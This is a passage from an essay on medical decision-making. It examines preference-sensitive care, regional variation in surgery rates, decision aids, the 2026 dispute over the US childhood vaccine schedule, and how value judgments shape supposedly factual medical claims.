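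The threshold depends on the survival gain. The next table keeps the risk of incontinence at 15 percent and uses an assumed range of 0.02 to 0.5 for reasonable men's weights, again only for illustration.

| Gain in survival | Men made incontinent per life saved | Worth having if *w* is below | Preference-sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 150 | About 0.007 | No, all reasonable weights favor going without treatment |
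| 3 points | 5 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 12 points | 1.25 | 0.8 | No, all reasonable weights favor treatment |

A better estimate of a patient's own risk can therefore take him out of the category. The trade-off is still there, but it has become so lopsided that reasonable differences in values no longer affect the answer. (A man with a *w* of 0.9 would still have the right to refuse a treatment that added 12 points.)

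This could happen to a whole group of patients at once. If 24 percent of the men stood to gain 12 points and the rest only 0.1, the average gain would be about 3 points, and a trial that reported only the average would make the choice look preference-sensitive for every man. It is right to treat the choice as preference-sensitive while nobody can tell the two groups apart, since 3 points is the best estimate for each man. But if a test could distinguish them, about a quarter of the men should have the treatment, the others should not, and none of them would need to think very hard about incontinence.

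The choice between surgery and monitoring for prostate cancer may be preference-sensitive. In the ProtecT trial, on average, about 5 fewer men in 100 developed metastases with surgery than with monitoring, but about 13 more in 100 were wearing pads for urine leakage at year 12. If only those two outcomes counted, surgery would be the better choice for a man who thought wearing pads was less than about a third as bad as having metastases. Men could easily disagree about how bad one is relative to the other.

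However, the risk of metastases varies greatly from man to man. Sushentsev, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term outcomes of cribriform-positive and cribriform-negative prostate cancer treated with radical prostatectomy*, re-examined tissue from 480 men in the trial who had had their prostates removed. In 143 of them, the cancer had a cribriform, or sieve-like, pattern under the microscope. All 21 men whose cancer later spread or killed them were in this group. An earlier review of the trial's biopsies had found that the extra risk of metastases under monitoring fell mostly on the 13 percent of men whose biopsies showed the pattern.

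If these findings hold up, most men would gain very little from surgery, and monitoring could be the right choice for nearly all of them. Men with the cribriform pattern might do better with radiotherapy. In the biopsy review, radiotherapy was associated with fewer metastases after 15 years than monitoring, while surgery seemed only to delay them. But the researchers made these comparisons long after the trial began, using small numbers of events. Biopsies also detected only about 40 percent of the cribriform cancers found after surgery, so a man whose biopsy doesn't show the pattern can't yet be confident that he is in the safer group.

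### Who decides what belongs in the category?

The threshold in this test is a ratio of two probabilities, so medical experts can estimate it once someone has settled which outcomes to count. Deciding which weights are reasonable, however, is a value judgment. A committee of physicians makes that judgment when it classes a treatment as effective care, because it assumes that no reasonable patient would weigh the outcomes differently enough to turn the treatment down. If Veatch was right, medical training gives the physicians no special authority to decide this.

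Physicians who think one option is right for nearly everyone may still be correct, as Dr. Garcia was about Mr. Johnson's toe. We can check by looking at what well-informed patients choose. If 99 percent of them choose that option, the rate the physicians think is right matches the rate informed patients choose.

If a committee classifies care as effective when there is a real trade-off, it presents physicians' values as medical facts. If it classifies care as preference-sensitive when there is hardly any trade-off, patients may think the evidence is evenly balanced, and some will turn down a treatment they would have wanted if they had understood it better.

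Critics accuse American health officials of doing this with childhood vaccines. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a schedule of vaccines, usually on the advice of its Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. The CDC recommends most of them for every child of a given age, but for some it calls for "shared clinical decision-making," which means there is no default and parents decide with a clinician for each child. In 2025, under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the CDC gave this label to the COVID-19 vaccine for healthy children. In January 2026 it did the same with several others, including the vaccines against flu and rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants.

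According to Techdirt, a blog openly hostile to Kennedy, the public case for the January change was that it would bring the United States into line with Denmark, a successful industrialized peer. A better argument would be that if a disease rarely does serious harm to children in a rich country, a vaccine against it does little for any one child, so a parent who worries a lot about rare side effects might reasonably decline it. An agency that tells such parents there is only one correct answer may also lose their trust, including on vaccines that matter more.

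Opponents reply that the United States is not much like Denmark. A Danish official cited by Techdirt noted that Denmark has free health care for everyone, a public that mostly trusts the government, and fewer serious outcomes from the diseases it doesn't vaccinate against. If so, the same vaccine does more good for an American child than for a Danish one, and it could be preference-sensitive care in Denmark but effective care in the United States. Techdirt also complains that the change skipped the usual scientific review. *'Chaos in communication'*, an article from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP, criticizes the label itself for adding to confusion.

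Much of this dispute is about facts. A parent deciding on a vaccine usually weighs a sore arm, perhaps a fever, and a very small risk of a serious reaction against the risk that the child will become badly ill. If serious illness is likelier than a serious reaction and at least as bad, a parent would need very unusual priorities to favor declining. Officials can't justify the new label by pointing to Denmark, because they would need to show, for each vaccine, that the risks of vaccinating and not vaccinating American children are close enough for reasonable parents to disagree.

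Vaccines also fit poorly into preference-sensitive care, a category Wennberg designed for decisions such as breast surgery and prostate cancer treatment. He wanted patients to choose because they live with the result. With a childhood vaccine, a parent chooses but the child lives with the result, as do the child's classmates if the disease is contagious.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and others soon sued over the changes, arguing that Kennedy had broken the law on how federal agencies make decisions, both in changing the schedule and in remaking the advisory committee. In March 2026 a federal district court sided with them for the time being, halting the new schedule and keeping Kennedy's appointees off the committee, as Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reported. The administration appealed and asked for a faster hearing, although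 the medical groups said it had stalled for months, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*.

President Trump also responded with an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and called on parents and doctors to space out the rest, Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reported. In a separate case, a federal judge in California let a group of states pursue their challenge to the cuts, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

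By September, CDC vaccine recommendations had largely stopped (Stobbe, 2026, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*). A federal appeals court in Boston heard the administration's appeal on October 6. The government's lawyer argued that the advisory committee could not meet because the court might block any new members too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The judges seemed doubtful about parts of the lower court's order, and one said he couldn't tell what authority it was based on (Law360, *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*).

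The appeal still seemed undecided in early December 2026. Because the lawsuit is about how Kennedy made the changes, the judges may never have to decide whether a flu shot is a matter of preference.

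## Whether informed patients choose differently

Wennberg thought that informed patients should determine how often doctors provide preference-sensitive care, but that they rarely did. In everyday practice, he wrote, medical opinion tends to dominate the choice of treatment, rather than the patient's preference. If he was right, doctors and patients don't usually follow the division of labor, even if they ought to.

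### Different doctors, different operations

Some of the earliest evidence comes from the 1930s, when the British pediatrician J. Alison Glover found that children in some school districts were about ten times as likely as children in others to have their tonsils out. According to the Dartmouth Atlas brief, a single physician, the school health officer, had the main say in each district. Glover tried to rule out differences in illness and environment, as far as the available data allowed. His best evidence came from the borough of Hornsey, where the tonsillectomy rate fell by a factor of ten within a year of a new health officer taking over, and stayed low for years. It is hard to think of anything other than the new officer that could have cut the rate so far and so fast, though this was not a randomized experiment and something else might have changed in Hornsey at the same time.

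Breast surgery in Ohio showed a similar pattern sixty years later. In 1992 and 1993, 48 percent of Medicare patients with early breast cancer in the Elyria region had a lumpectomy, compared with 23 percent in nearby Cleveland and less than 12 percent in Columbus. If patients' preferences explained these figures, women in Elyria would have been about four times as likely to want a lumpectomy as women in Columbus. Long drives to a radiation clinic might account for some of the gap, but that seems less likely in Columbus because it is a large city.

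In Rapid City, South Dakota, only about 1 percent of women had a lumpectomy. A reporter who went there found that one surgeon did nearly all the region's breast cancer operations. The surgeon strongly favored mastectomy and did not offer his patients lumpectomy.

A general taste for surgery can't explain the differences Wennberg found between Boston and New Haven in his early work. The two cities had similar populations and almost the same overall rate of surgery, but each had more of some operations and fewer of others. People in New Haven were more than twice as likely to have heart bypass surgery and 50 percent more likely to have a hysterectomy, while Bostonians were twice as likely to have surgery on the carotid artery in the neck and 50 percent more likely to have a hip replaced.

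The Dartmouth Atlas researchers measured this kind of variation for four orthopedic operations across 306 regions in 2002 and 2003. Their score, the systematic component of variation, allows for chance and can be used to compare common operations with rare ones. Hip fracture repair, which nearly everyone with a broken hip needs, scored 14.3. Knee replacement scored 53.6, hip replacement 69.5 and back surgery 103.8. The next table shows how much rates could differ within one part of one state, even after adjustment for age, sex and race.

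| Rate compared with Manhattan's | Knee replacement | Hip replacement | Back surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Myers | 3.1 times | 1.9 times | More than 3 times |
| Sarasota | 2.6 times | 1.9 times | More than 3 times |
| Fort Lauderdale | 1.8 times | 1.7 times | About 2 times |
| Miami | 1.3 times | 0.9 times | 1.4 times |

The number of surgeons doesn't explain these differences. Some regions had more than four times as many orthopedic surgeons per person as others but did not have higher rates of knee replacement. The Dartmouth researchers thought the local surgeons' specialties mattered more. Far more people have knees bad enough for surgery than ever have the operation, so a surgeon who likes replacing knees will always find suitable patients, and so will a colleague who prefers to operate on backs.

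### How much of the variation comes from patients

The Dartmouth researchers mostly argued by elimination. They thought it very unlikely that illness or informed preferences could differ so sharply between neighboring regions, so they attributed the differences to doctors. Wennberg, Brownlee and colleagues (2008) argued the same about health spending in a paper addressed to Congress and the incoming Obama administration, writing that patients in high-spending regions were neither sicker nor keener on having more care than patients elsewhere. Other researchers have since measured how much patients contribute to regional differences, and found that they contribute more than the Dartmouth argument suggests.

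Hawker (2001), in *Determining the need for hip and knee arthroplasty*, compared an area of Ontario where hip and knee replacements were common with one where they were rare. Her team sent questionnaires to everyone aged 55 or older, more than 48,000 people, and 72 percent responded. The team then used examinations and X-rays to confirm who had severe arthritis and could safely have surgery, and interviewed those people about whether they would want it.

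| | High-rate area | Low-rate area |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for surgery, per 1,000 people | 36.3 | 28.5 |
| Share of those definitely willing to have it | 14.9 percent | 8.5 percent |
| Suitable and willing, per 1,000 people | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The Dartmouth brief used Hawker's work to show that few suitable patients want surgery, which is true in both areas. But it did not mention that the high-rate area had over twice as many people who were both suitable and willing. Most of that difference came from willingness. In her published work, Hawker concluded that need and willingness explained the difference in surgery rates "in part." She made a stronger claim in a press account on ScienceBlog (2001): "Once you take need and willingness into consideration, the area variation is expected."

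Another Ontario study also suggests that surgeons in high-rate areas were not simply operating on people who didn't need it. van Walraven, Paterson and colleagues had specialists review cases of hip and knee replacement from high-rate and low-rate regions. Two rheumatologists judged about 11 percent of the operations inappropriate in both. Two orthopedic surgeons found slightly fewer inappropriate operations in the high-rate regions, 6.3 percent against 10.4 percent. (The specialists did not agree with each other about the rest. The surgeons called 80 percent of all the operations appropriate, and the rheumatologists only 63 percent.)

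These results weaken the argument by elimination, but they don't show that patients' values were responsible. People may be more willing to have a knee replacement if their doctor speaks well of the operation and their neighbors have done well with it, so local doctors' enthusiasm could have produced the willingness that Hawker measured. A survey of two places at one time can't show whether the enthusiasm or the willingness came first.

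In Hornsey, the same children got a new doctor. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016), in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, instead studied patients who move away and get new doctors. In 2010, Medicare spent $14,423 on the average patient in Miami and $7,819 in Minneapolis. If Miami's doctors caused the difference, a woman who moves from Miami to Minneapolis should see her care drop to the Minneapolis level as soon as she arrives. She should keep getting as much care as before if the cause was that Miami's patients are sicker or want more treatment.

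The three economists used records from 1998 to 2008 on about 2.5 million Medicare patients over 65, of whom about half a million had moved to another region. They adjusted spending for local prices, so that it measured the amount of care, and treated the logarithm of each patient's yearly care as a sum:

log(care) = patient part + place part + adjustments for age, year and the move itself

When patients move, the patient part goes with them but the place part does not. The researchers then compared the half of regions that used the most care with the half that used the least. The gap was 0.283 on this scale, so patients in the upper half got roughly a third more care. Patients accounted for 0.132 of this gap, or 47 percent, and places for the other 0.151. Between Miami and Minneapolis, patients accounted for 30 percent of the gap, though an estimate for one pair of cities is much less precise.

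These patients did not move at random, and people often move because of their health or to be near their children. The method allows for this as long as people whose need for care is rising aren't especially likely to move to high-use regions. The records fit that assumption fairly well. Patients' use of care changed abruptly in the year they moved, by about half the difference between their old and new regions, and then stayed almost flat for up to nine years. Moves to high-use and low-use regions had similar effects in opposite directions. If patients had been continuing treatments they started before the move, those leaving high-use regions should have changed less than those moving to them.

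Patients mattered much more for some kinds of care than for others.

| Type of care | Share of the regional gap due to patients |
|---|---|
| Going to an emergency room | 71 percent |
| Preventive care | 61 percent |
| Being admitted to a hospital | 41 percent |
| Seeing a specialist | 32 percent |
| Imaging tests | 14 percent |
| Other diagnostic tests | 9 percent |

People can take themselves to an emergency room, but it is usually a doctor who orders a scan. Wennberg would probably have expected this pattern. The researchers gave no separate figure for elective surgery. It may fall between the two, since a patient can refuse an operation but can't have one unless a surgeon agrees.

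The 47 percent attributed to patients includes differences in how sick they are, so it doesn't measure their values alone. Finkelstein and colleagues estimated that patients' health could explain between 22 and 37 percent of the regional gap, depending on how they measured health. That leaves roughly 10 to 25 percent for preferences and illness that the records miss. This division is uncertain because people who like going to the doctor also collect more diagnoses, and so look sicker in the records.

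### What doctors believe

In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (2019), Cutler, Skinner and colleagues tried to measure doctors' beliefs and patients' preferences directly by surveying both groups. Jonathan Skinner had also co-written the 2008 Dartmouth paper. They asked doctors how they would treat imaginary patients, including two men, aged 75 and 85, whose heart failure was so severe that they had symptoms even at rest. Both men were already taking all the medicines likely to help. About half of such patients die within a year.

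Guidelines called for doctors to discuss palliative care, which aims at comfort, with both men. Only 29 percent of cardiologists said they would do so most of the time with the 75-year-old, while 62 percent said they would usually recommend an implanted defibrillator, which the guidelines advised against for patients that sick. The researchers called doctors "cowboys" if they regularly recommended intensive treatment beyond the guidelines, and "comforters" if they regularly raised palliative care. About a quarter of the doctors were cowboys and somewhat more than a third were comforters.

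In a separate survey of Medicare patients, almost three-quarters said they would want a heart test for new chest pain even if their doctor thought it unnecessary. Only 8 percent clearly wanted aggressive treatment at the end of life, such as going on a respirator to live another week or month. Forty-eight percent said they would take drugs to feel better even if doing so might shorten their lives.

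The researchers then compared the answers with what Medicare spent on patients in their last two years of life in 74 regions. The shares of cowboys and comforters, together with how often doctors asked patients to come back for routine visits, accounted for 62 percent of the variation in spending between regions. Patients' preferences alone accounted for 20 percent. A model that included both accounted for 66 percent, so patients' answers added little to what the doctors' answers already predicted.

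The extra treatment did not seem to help people live longer. Among 560,392 Medicare patients who had heart attacks, spending was higher where more doctors were cowboys, but survival was no better. Cutler and colleagues estimated, in what they admitted was conjecture, that end-of-life spending would fall by 35 percent if no doctors were cowboys, all were comforters, and all followed the guidelines on return visits.

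The survey probably underestimates the importance of patients' preferences. On average, only about 20 patients answered per region, and their answers about situations they had never faced are a rough guide to what they would want. Even fewer doctors answered per region, but each doctor treats many patients.

Cutler and colleagues also used "beliefs" broadly, for whatever differences between doctors remained after accounting for money and how their practices were organized. A cardiologist who recommends the defibrillator may overestimate how well it works, which would be a factual mistake. He may also think that even a tiny chance of more time is worth the discomfort, which is a judgment about someone else's life. The survey can't separate these two reasons, and Eddy would have put them in different steps of the decision.

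### How the two results fit together

The two studies' results look much more alike when we allow for differences in illness. Patients account for nearly half the variation in the migration study and very little in the study by Cutler and colleagues, but a large part of the patients' share in the migration study is illness. Cutler and colleagues removed much of the difference in illness by looking at people who were all close to death. If we set measured health aside in the migration study too, a rough calculation attributes about 70 to 85 percent of the remaining variation to places, though a "place" includes hospitals and neighbors as well as doctors.

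They also overlap directly. Finkelstein and colleagues used the same survey of doctors and found that regions with more cowboy cardiologists tended to have larger place effects. When Cutler and colleagues looked at all Medicare spending instead of spending near death, patients' preferences mattered more, with lower spending in regions where more people said they would choose comfort.

The 2008 Dartmouth paper was therefore probably wrong that patients in high-spending regions were no sicker than others, but right that the doctors mattered a great deal. The implications for preference-sensitive care are less clear, because both economic studies looked mainly at total spending or care near death, much of which Wennberg would have called supply-sensitive. Hawker did study elective surgery and found that patients' willingness to have it differed considerably between areas.

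Neither kind of variation is necessarily good or bad. Finkelstein and colleagues pointed out that doctors in a region may do more of an operation because they are better at it, and that patients may ask for more care because they are misinformed. To find out whether the right people are having surgery, researchers have to ask individual patients what they want.

### What patients want and what doctors think they want

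*Fallacy of the Five-Year Survival in Lung Cancer* (1978), by the physician Barbara McNeil and two colleagues, examined how patients' values affect the choice between surgery and radiation. Doctors usually compared treatments by how many patients were alive after five years, and surgery did better on that measure. But some patients died from the operation itself, so radiation was safer in the short run. McNeil's team interviewed 14 patients about how much they valued the near future compared with later years. Some cared so much about the near future that radiation would have suited them better. For example, a man who most wants to see his daughter married in the spring might sensibly choose radiation despite its lower five-year survival rate.

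In *Speech and Survival* (1981), McNeil and the same two colleagues asked 37 healthy volunteers, all firefighters or business executives, about cancer of the larynx. Removing the larynx gave the better chance of survival but took away the patient's natural voice, while radiation could preserve it. About one in five would have chosen radiation despite the lower chance of survival. The volunteers did not have cancer, and some might have felt differently if they had. Still, a surgeon who assumed that they all wanted the longest possible life would have been wrong about a fair number of them.

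Both studies were small, and neither was a randomized trial. They show that people differ, but not how well doctors can tell what a patient wants. Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn addressed that question in *Stop the Silent Misdiagnosis* (2012), drawing on earlier surveys. Doctors believed that 71 percent of women with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7 percent of patients did. Doctors also believed that 96 percent of breast cancer patients considering chemotherapy would rate living as long as possible as a top priority, but the actual figure was 59 percent.

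The title refers to a misdiagnosis of the patient's preferences, which is silent because nobody is likely to notice it. A surgeon may discover a missed tumor when it grows. But he may never learn that a woman whose breast he removed would have chosen to keep it had she been informed, because the operation went well and she thanked him.

These figures compare doctors' guesses about patients in general with what patients said. A doctor could get the average wrong and still understand her own patient, particularly if she asked what the patient wanted. However, Wennberg and colleagues thought that doctors often don't ask. Patients commonly leave the decision to the doctor because they assume the doctor can tell which treatment they would prefer, and doctors often assume the same. The errors can favor either operation. A doctor who overestimates how much women want to keep the breast will steer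 some of them toward lumpectomy, while the surgeon in Rapid City steered his patients toward mastectomy.

### What patients chose once they knew more

Decision aids offer a more direct test. These are leaflets, videos or programs that set out the options and help patients work out what matters to them. In the early 1990s, urology clinics at Kaiser Permanente in Denver and Group Health Cooperative in Seattle introduced one for men with an enlarged prostate, a noncancerous condition that can make urinating difficult. The men could choose between surgery and watchful waiting. According to the Dartmouth Atlas brief, the rate of prostate surgery among the two groups' members then fell by 40 percent. The rate did not change at Group Health's control site in Tacoma.

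The new rate was at the very low end of the national range, which suggests that surgeons elsewhere were operating on many men who would have declined if they had known more. Wennberg and colleagues reported that only about 20 percent of eligible men wanted this surgery once they were fully informed. But clinics were not randomly assigned to get the decision aid. The Tacoma comparison makes it less likely that a new drug or a national trend caused the drop, though it can't rule out a cause particular to Denver and Seattle, such as urologists who were already losing enthusiasm for the operation.

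Group Health later introduced decision aids for hip and knee arthritis. David Arterburn and colleagues (2012) compared more than 9,000 patients from before and after the change. Over six months, patients in the later group had 26 percent fewer hip replacements and 38 percent fewer knee replacements, and their care cost 12 to 21 percent less. This study wasn't randomized either, and its comparison group came from an earlier period, so other changes in the meantime could have contributed. It also covered only six months of care, so some patients may only have delayed surgery.

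Randomized trials avoid most of these problems. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) combined 209 trials, which involved 107,698 participants and covered 71 decisions, from cancer screening to joint replacement. Each trial compared a decision aid with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Trials | Participants |
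|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice that matched the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | 9,377 |
| Knowledge of the options | About 12 points higher out of 100 | 107 | 25,492 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | 7,796 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28 percent less likely | 21 | 4,348 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 | 3,707 |

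The first row matters most for the division of labor because it concerns whether patients made informed choices that fit their values. In a hypothetical group where 40 percent of patients made such a choice under usual care, about 70 percent would do so with a decision aid. Decision aids could plausibly make such a choice anywhere from 1.44 to 2.13 times as likely. The reviewers had moderate confidence in this result, but high confidence in the other four.

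This result calls for some caution, partly because only about a tenth of the trials measured it. Patients also had to be informed to count as successes, so part of the improvement may be that they knew more. And patients who have just spent half an hour sorting out their values may describe them in a way that fits the choice they are about to make. Even so, this evidence is better than any comparison of regions, because the trials assigned the decision aid at random.

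Low regret is weak evidence that patients got the right treatment. Someone who never learned about the alternative has little to regret, and people often make peace with what has happened to them. So patients may not report more regret even if usual care often gives them treatments they wouldn't have chosen. Lack of time is not a strong argument against decision aids. Using one during an appointment added only about a minute and a half, and giving it to patients beforehand made no clear difference to the length of the visit.

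Leo (2013) reports in *Multiple Choice* that recent studies suggest patients' decisions vary more as they learn more about the risks and benefits. He describes Pamela Hartzband and Jerome Groopman, Harvard physicians who are married to each other. Some of Hartzband's patients have to decide whether to have thyroid surgery after repeated biopsies have failed to rule out cancer. When they ask what she would do, she says that she would watch and wait, but that her husband "would have had the surgery yesterday." If Wennberg's program succeeded, treatment would depend less on which surgeon a patient saw, but patients of the same surgeon might well make different choices more often.

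Decision aids seem to reduce surgery overall. Wennberg and colleagues wrote that, with few exceptions, trials had found less demand for surgery among patients who used the aids. They estimated that Medicare might save as much as 30 percent of its spending on surgery if it followed informed patients' choices. But the Dartmouth Atlas brief conceded that nobody knew how much elective surgery patients would want in the long run if shared decision making became normal everywhere.

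In some places, informed patients might want more operations. Few of the people with bad joints in Hawker's survey wanted surgery, but ScienceBlog reported that both areas had an unmet need for it, and that the need was greater in the area that already had more operations. Patient Care Online described a later study by Hawker and colleagues in which only 31 percent of the participants who were willing to have a joint replaced had the operation during the study. So did 10.4 percent of those who were unsure or unwilling, and some of the unwilling had presumably changed their minds.

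## Whether medical facts can be free of values

Decision aids give patients the facts first and then help them consult their values. But someone has to decide which outcomes an aid lists, what to call them, which findings are reliable enough to include and how to word the numbers. The fact-value division of labor assumes that physicians and researchers can do this without bringing in their own values. Veatch and Brock both doubted that assumption. Brown (2025), in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, considers this doubt almost as commonplace as the fact-value distinction itself, but thinks people still underestimate how fundamental it is.

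Values can affect medical facts through the choice of outcomes, the definition of terms, the standard of evidence and the wording of results. Some of these effects are more harmful than others, because a patient who knows about a value judgment can sometimes correct for it.

### Which outcomes researchers study and physicians mention

Before a trial produces any results, its designers choose the patients, the treatments, the outcomes and the statistical methods. Harvard and Winsberg (2022), in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, give the example of a trial that compares two arthritis drugs, adalimumab and methotrexate, and so will show nothing about how well a third drug, sulfasalazine, works. The choice of drugs can be judged only by how well it suits a purpose, not as true or false, and people's purposes depend on what they care about.

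The choice of which outcomes to measure can greatly affect how a patient sees his options. If the ProtecT researchers had counted only deaths from prostate cancer and not asked about side effects, all their figures could still have been correct. But a patient would have seen three nearly identical options and no reason to think hard about which he wanted.

Brown worries that the people who make these choices may not want the same things as patients. People who work in public health, for example, probably value health somewhat more than the average person, who may care more about alcohol and tasty food. Researchers also need impressive results to publish, and some have financial interests in what they find. Brown argues that the published evidence therefore tends to overstate the benefits of treatments and understate their harms. This problem differs from the choice of outcomes because an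 overstated benefit is a factual error that a better trial can expose, while a trial that didn't measure incontinence may contain no errors.

Physicians also select which facts to tell patients. Brown describes the British case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015), in which an obstetrician, Dr. McLellan, did not warn Mrs. Montgomery about shoulder dystocia, a complication in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. McLellan acknowledged that a warning would probably have made her patient prefer a cesarean section, which she did not think was in the patient's interest. Like Spence, the surgeon in *Canterbury*, she withheld a fact because of what the patient might do with it. The complication occurred, and the baby was starved of oxygen and developed cerebral palsy. The case changed British law on what physicians must disclose.

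Telling patients everything would not solve the problem. Brown notes that physicians who fear breaking disclosure rules may overwhelm patients with details they can't interpret, which makes the important risks harder to find. So a physician has to choose which facts to present, based on either her own idea of what matters or the patient's. To use the patient's, she has to learn something about it before she presents the facts.

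### What counts as a disease or a serious risk

Many medical terms combine a finding with a value judgment. Blood pressure rises by degrees, for example, so physicians have to pick a level to call high, and the right level depends partly on how much risk is worth treating. Harvard and Winsberg point out that diagnostic criteria can change as researchers learn more, but that what they learn doesn't determine what the disease "truly" is. Calling a treatment "medically indicated" means that the patient's condition justifies it, and tests can establish only the condition.

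In American abortion law, a lot depends on such terms. Ohio may restrict abortion once a fetus is viable, except when the treating physician judges it necessary for the patient's life or health. Texas bans abortion unless, in "reasonable medical judgment," the pregnancy threatens the patient's life or poses a serious risk of substantially impairing a major bodily function. The test is what a reasonably prudent physician would conclude. The Texas Supreme Court ruled that this standard was not ambiguous. *Objective Standards of Medical Judgment* argues that it is, because medical judgment includes physicians' own views about harm and benefit, and reasonable physicians differ in those views.

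The article's main example is a woman with gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that begins in pregnancy. One study found that it raises the risk of cardiovascular disease by 40 percent, or 8 percentage points, since 20 percent of the women in the comparison group had the disease. A physician might call this a serious risk if the patient were the only caregiver for three children, one of whom would never live independently. Another physician, who believes abortion harms a person, might say 8 points is not serious enough.

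The example is weakened by the fact that an association between gestational diabetes and later heart disease does not show that ending the pregnancy would remove the extra risk. But the point about the word "serious" does not depend on that. The example also gives some support to the division of labor, because both physicians accept the 8 points and disagree only about how much they matter. In Eddy's terms, the Texas statute requires physicians to take the second step of a decision, comparing how desirable the outcomes are, and treats the result as part of the first step.

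*Objective Standards of Medical Judgment* considers having legislators or courts define medical judgment as the evidence plus the patient's values, leaving out the physician's. It objects that this would rule out shared decision making and would probably demand the impossible, since nobody can practice medicine without judging what is harmful or beneficial. The second objection seems too strong when applied to what physicians can tell patients. A physician with firm views about abortion can still say "8 points" and ask the patient how much that matters to her.

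The argument is more convincing as a claim about what physicians will do. The article imagines a neurosurgeon with gangrene in one hand who asks for a difficult, risky operation to save it instead of an amputation. Two equally skilled surgeons could agree on the odds and on how much the hand means to him, yet one might refuse to operate because she thinks the risk is too great. The patient can choose only among the options physicians are willing to offer, and physicians' values affect which options those are.

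### How much evidence is enough

After researchers have chosen their outcomes and defined their terms, they still have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject a hypothesis. The philosopher Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision requires values too. Scientists can never completely verify a hypothesis, and how strong the evidence should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we would need less evidence to accept that a batch of belt buckles was not defective. Philosophers call the risk of being wrong in such a decision inductive risk.

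The harms of two possible errors determine how much evidence a diagnosis needs. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has a disease. If the physician treats a patient who doesn't have it, the harm of this false positive, C_FP, might include side effects and needless worry. If she fails to treat a patient who does have it, the harm of this false negative is C_FN. C_FP and C_FN measure how much worse things go than if she had made the right decision.

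If she treats, she is wrong only when the disease is absent, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If she doesn't treat, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Treatment is therefore better when

*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the threshold:

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

| How bad a miss is | Treat if the probability is above |
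|---|---|
| As bad as a false alarm | 50 percent |
| 4 times as bad | 20 percent |
| 9 times as bad | 10 percent |
| 99 times as bad | 1 percent |

In *Inductive risk*, Dressel (2022) derives a more general threshold from the expected value of four outcomes: acting rightly, acting wrongly, holding back rightly and holding back wrongly. It reduces to this one when each cost is the difference in value between a wrong decision and the right one.

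Suppose two physicians agree that a patient has a 15 percent chance of a blood clot in the lung. One thinks that missing a clot is nine times as bad as treating one that isn't there, so she tells the patient, "We should treat this as a clot." The other thinks the two errors are equally bad and says, "I don't think it's a clot." They disagree only about how bad each error would be, though they seem to disagree about what is in the patient's lung. Most of the harm from either error would fall on the patient, so under the division of labor the patient should weigh the two errors. A physician who expects a lawsuit over a missed clot but not over a needless prescription may treat at a lower probability of a clot than the patient would choose.

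*Objective Standards of Medical Judgment* applies Rudner's argument to the other exception in Texas law, for conditions that threaten the patient's life. Two physicians might have the same evidence about a pregnancy complication but disagree about whether a fetus is a person. The one who believes it is may demand stronger evidence before calling the complication life-threatening, because she considers a mistaken abortion much worse than the other physician does.

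Researchers make similar decisions well before anyone reaches a diagnosis. In *Inductive risk and values in science*, Douglas (2000) argued that the consequences of error matter within research too, using studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, as examples. A pathologist may have to decide whether a borderline patch of animal tissue is a tumor. Counting doubtful cases as tumors makes it more likely that a harmless chemical will look dangerous, while leaving them out makes it more likely that a dangerous one will look safe.

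Clinical trials use a similar rule. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5 percent of the time if the treatment had no effect. Brown points out that this convention reflects a judgment about which errors are worse. A patient with a fatal disease and no other options might reasonably accept weaker evidence that a drug works, while a healthy person considering a preventive pill might want stronger evidence.

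### Could physicians just report the probabilities?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists should say how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject any, and let other people decide what to do.

His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A physician vaccinating a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a veterinarian vaccinating a pet monkey. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe may serve one of them badly, but if she gives them both the probability, each can apply a separate threshold. Medical ethicists later proposed much the same division of labor for physicians and patients. In the case of the blood clot, it would mean telling the patient that the chance is 15 percent and helping her think about how much worse a miss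 would be.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that someone who reports that the probability is 15 percent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 15 percent, and so has decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he admitted that the objection was one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

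The threshold formula suggests a more practical answer. Reporting probabilities does not eliminate the physician's value judgments, but it greatly reduces their influence. If the physician says 15 percent when the best estimate is 17 percent, her error leads to the wrong decision only for patients whose threshold lies between those figures, those who think a miss is about five to six times as bad as a false alarm. But if she says, "It isn't a clot," she misleads everyone who thinks a miss is more than about six times as bad.

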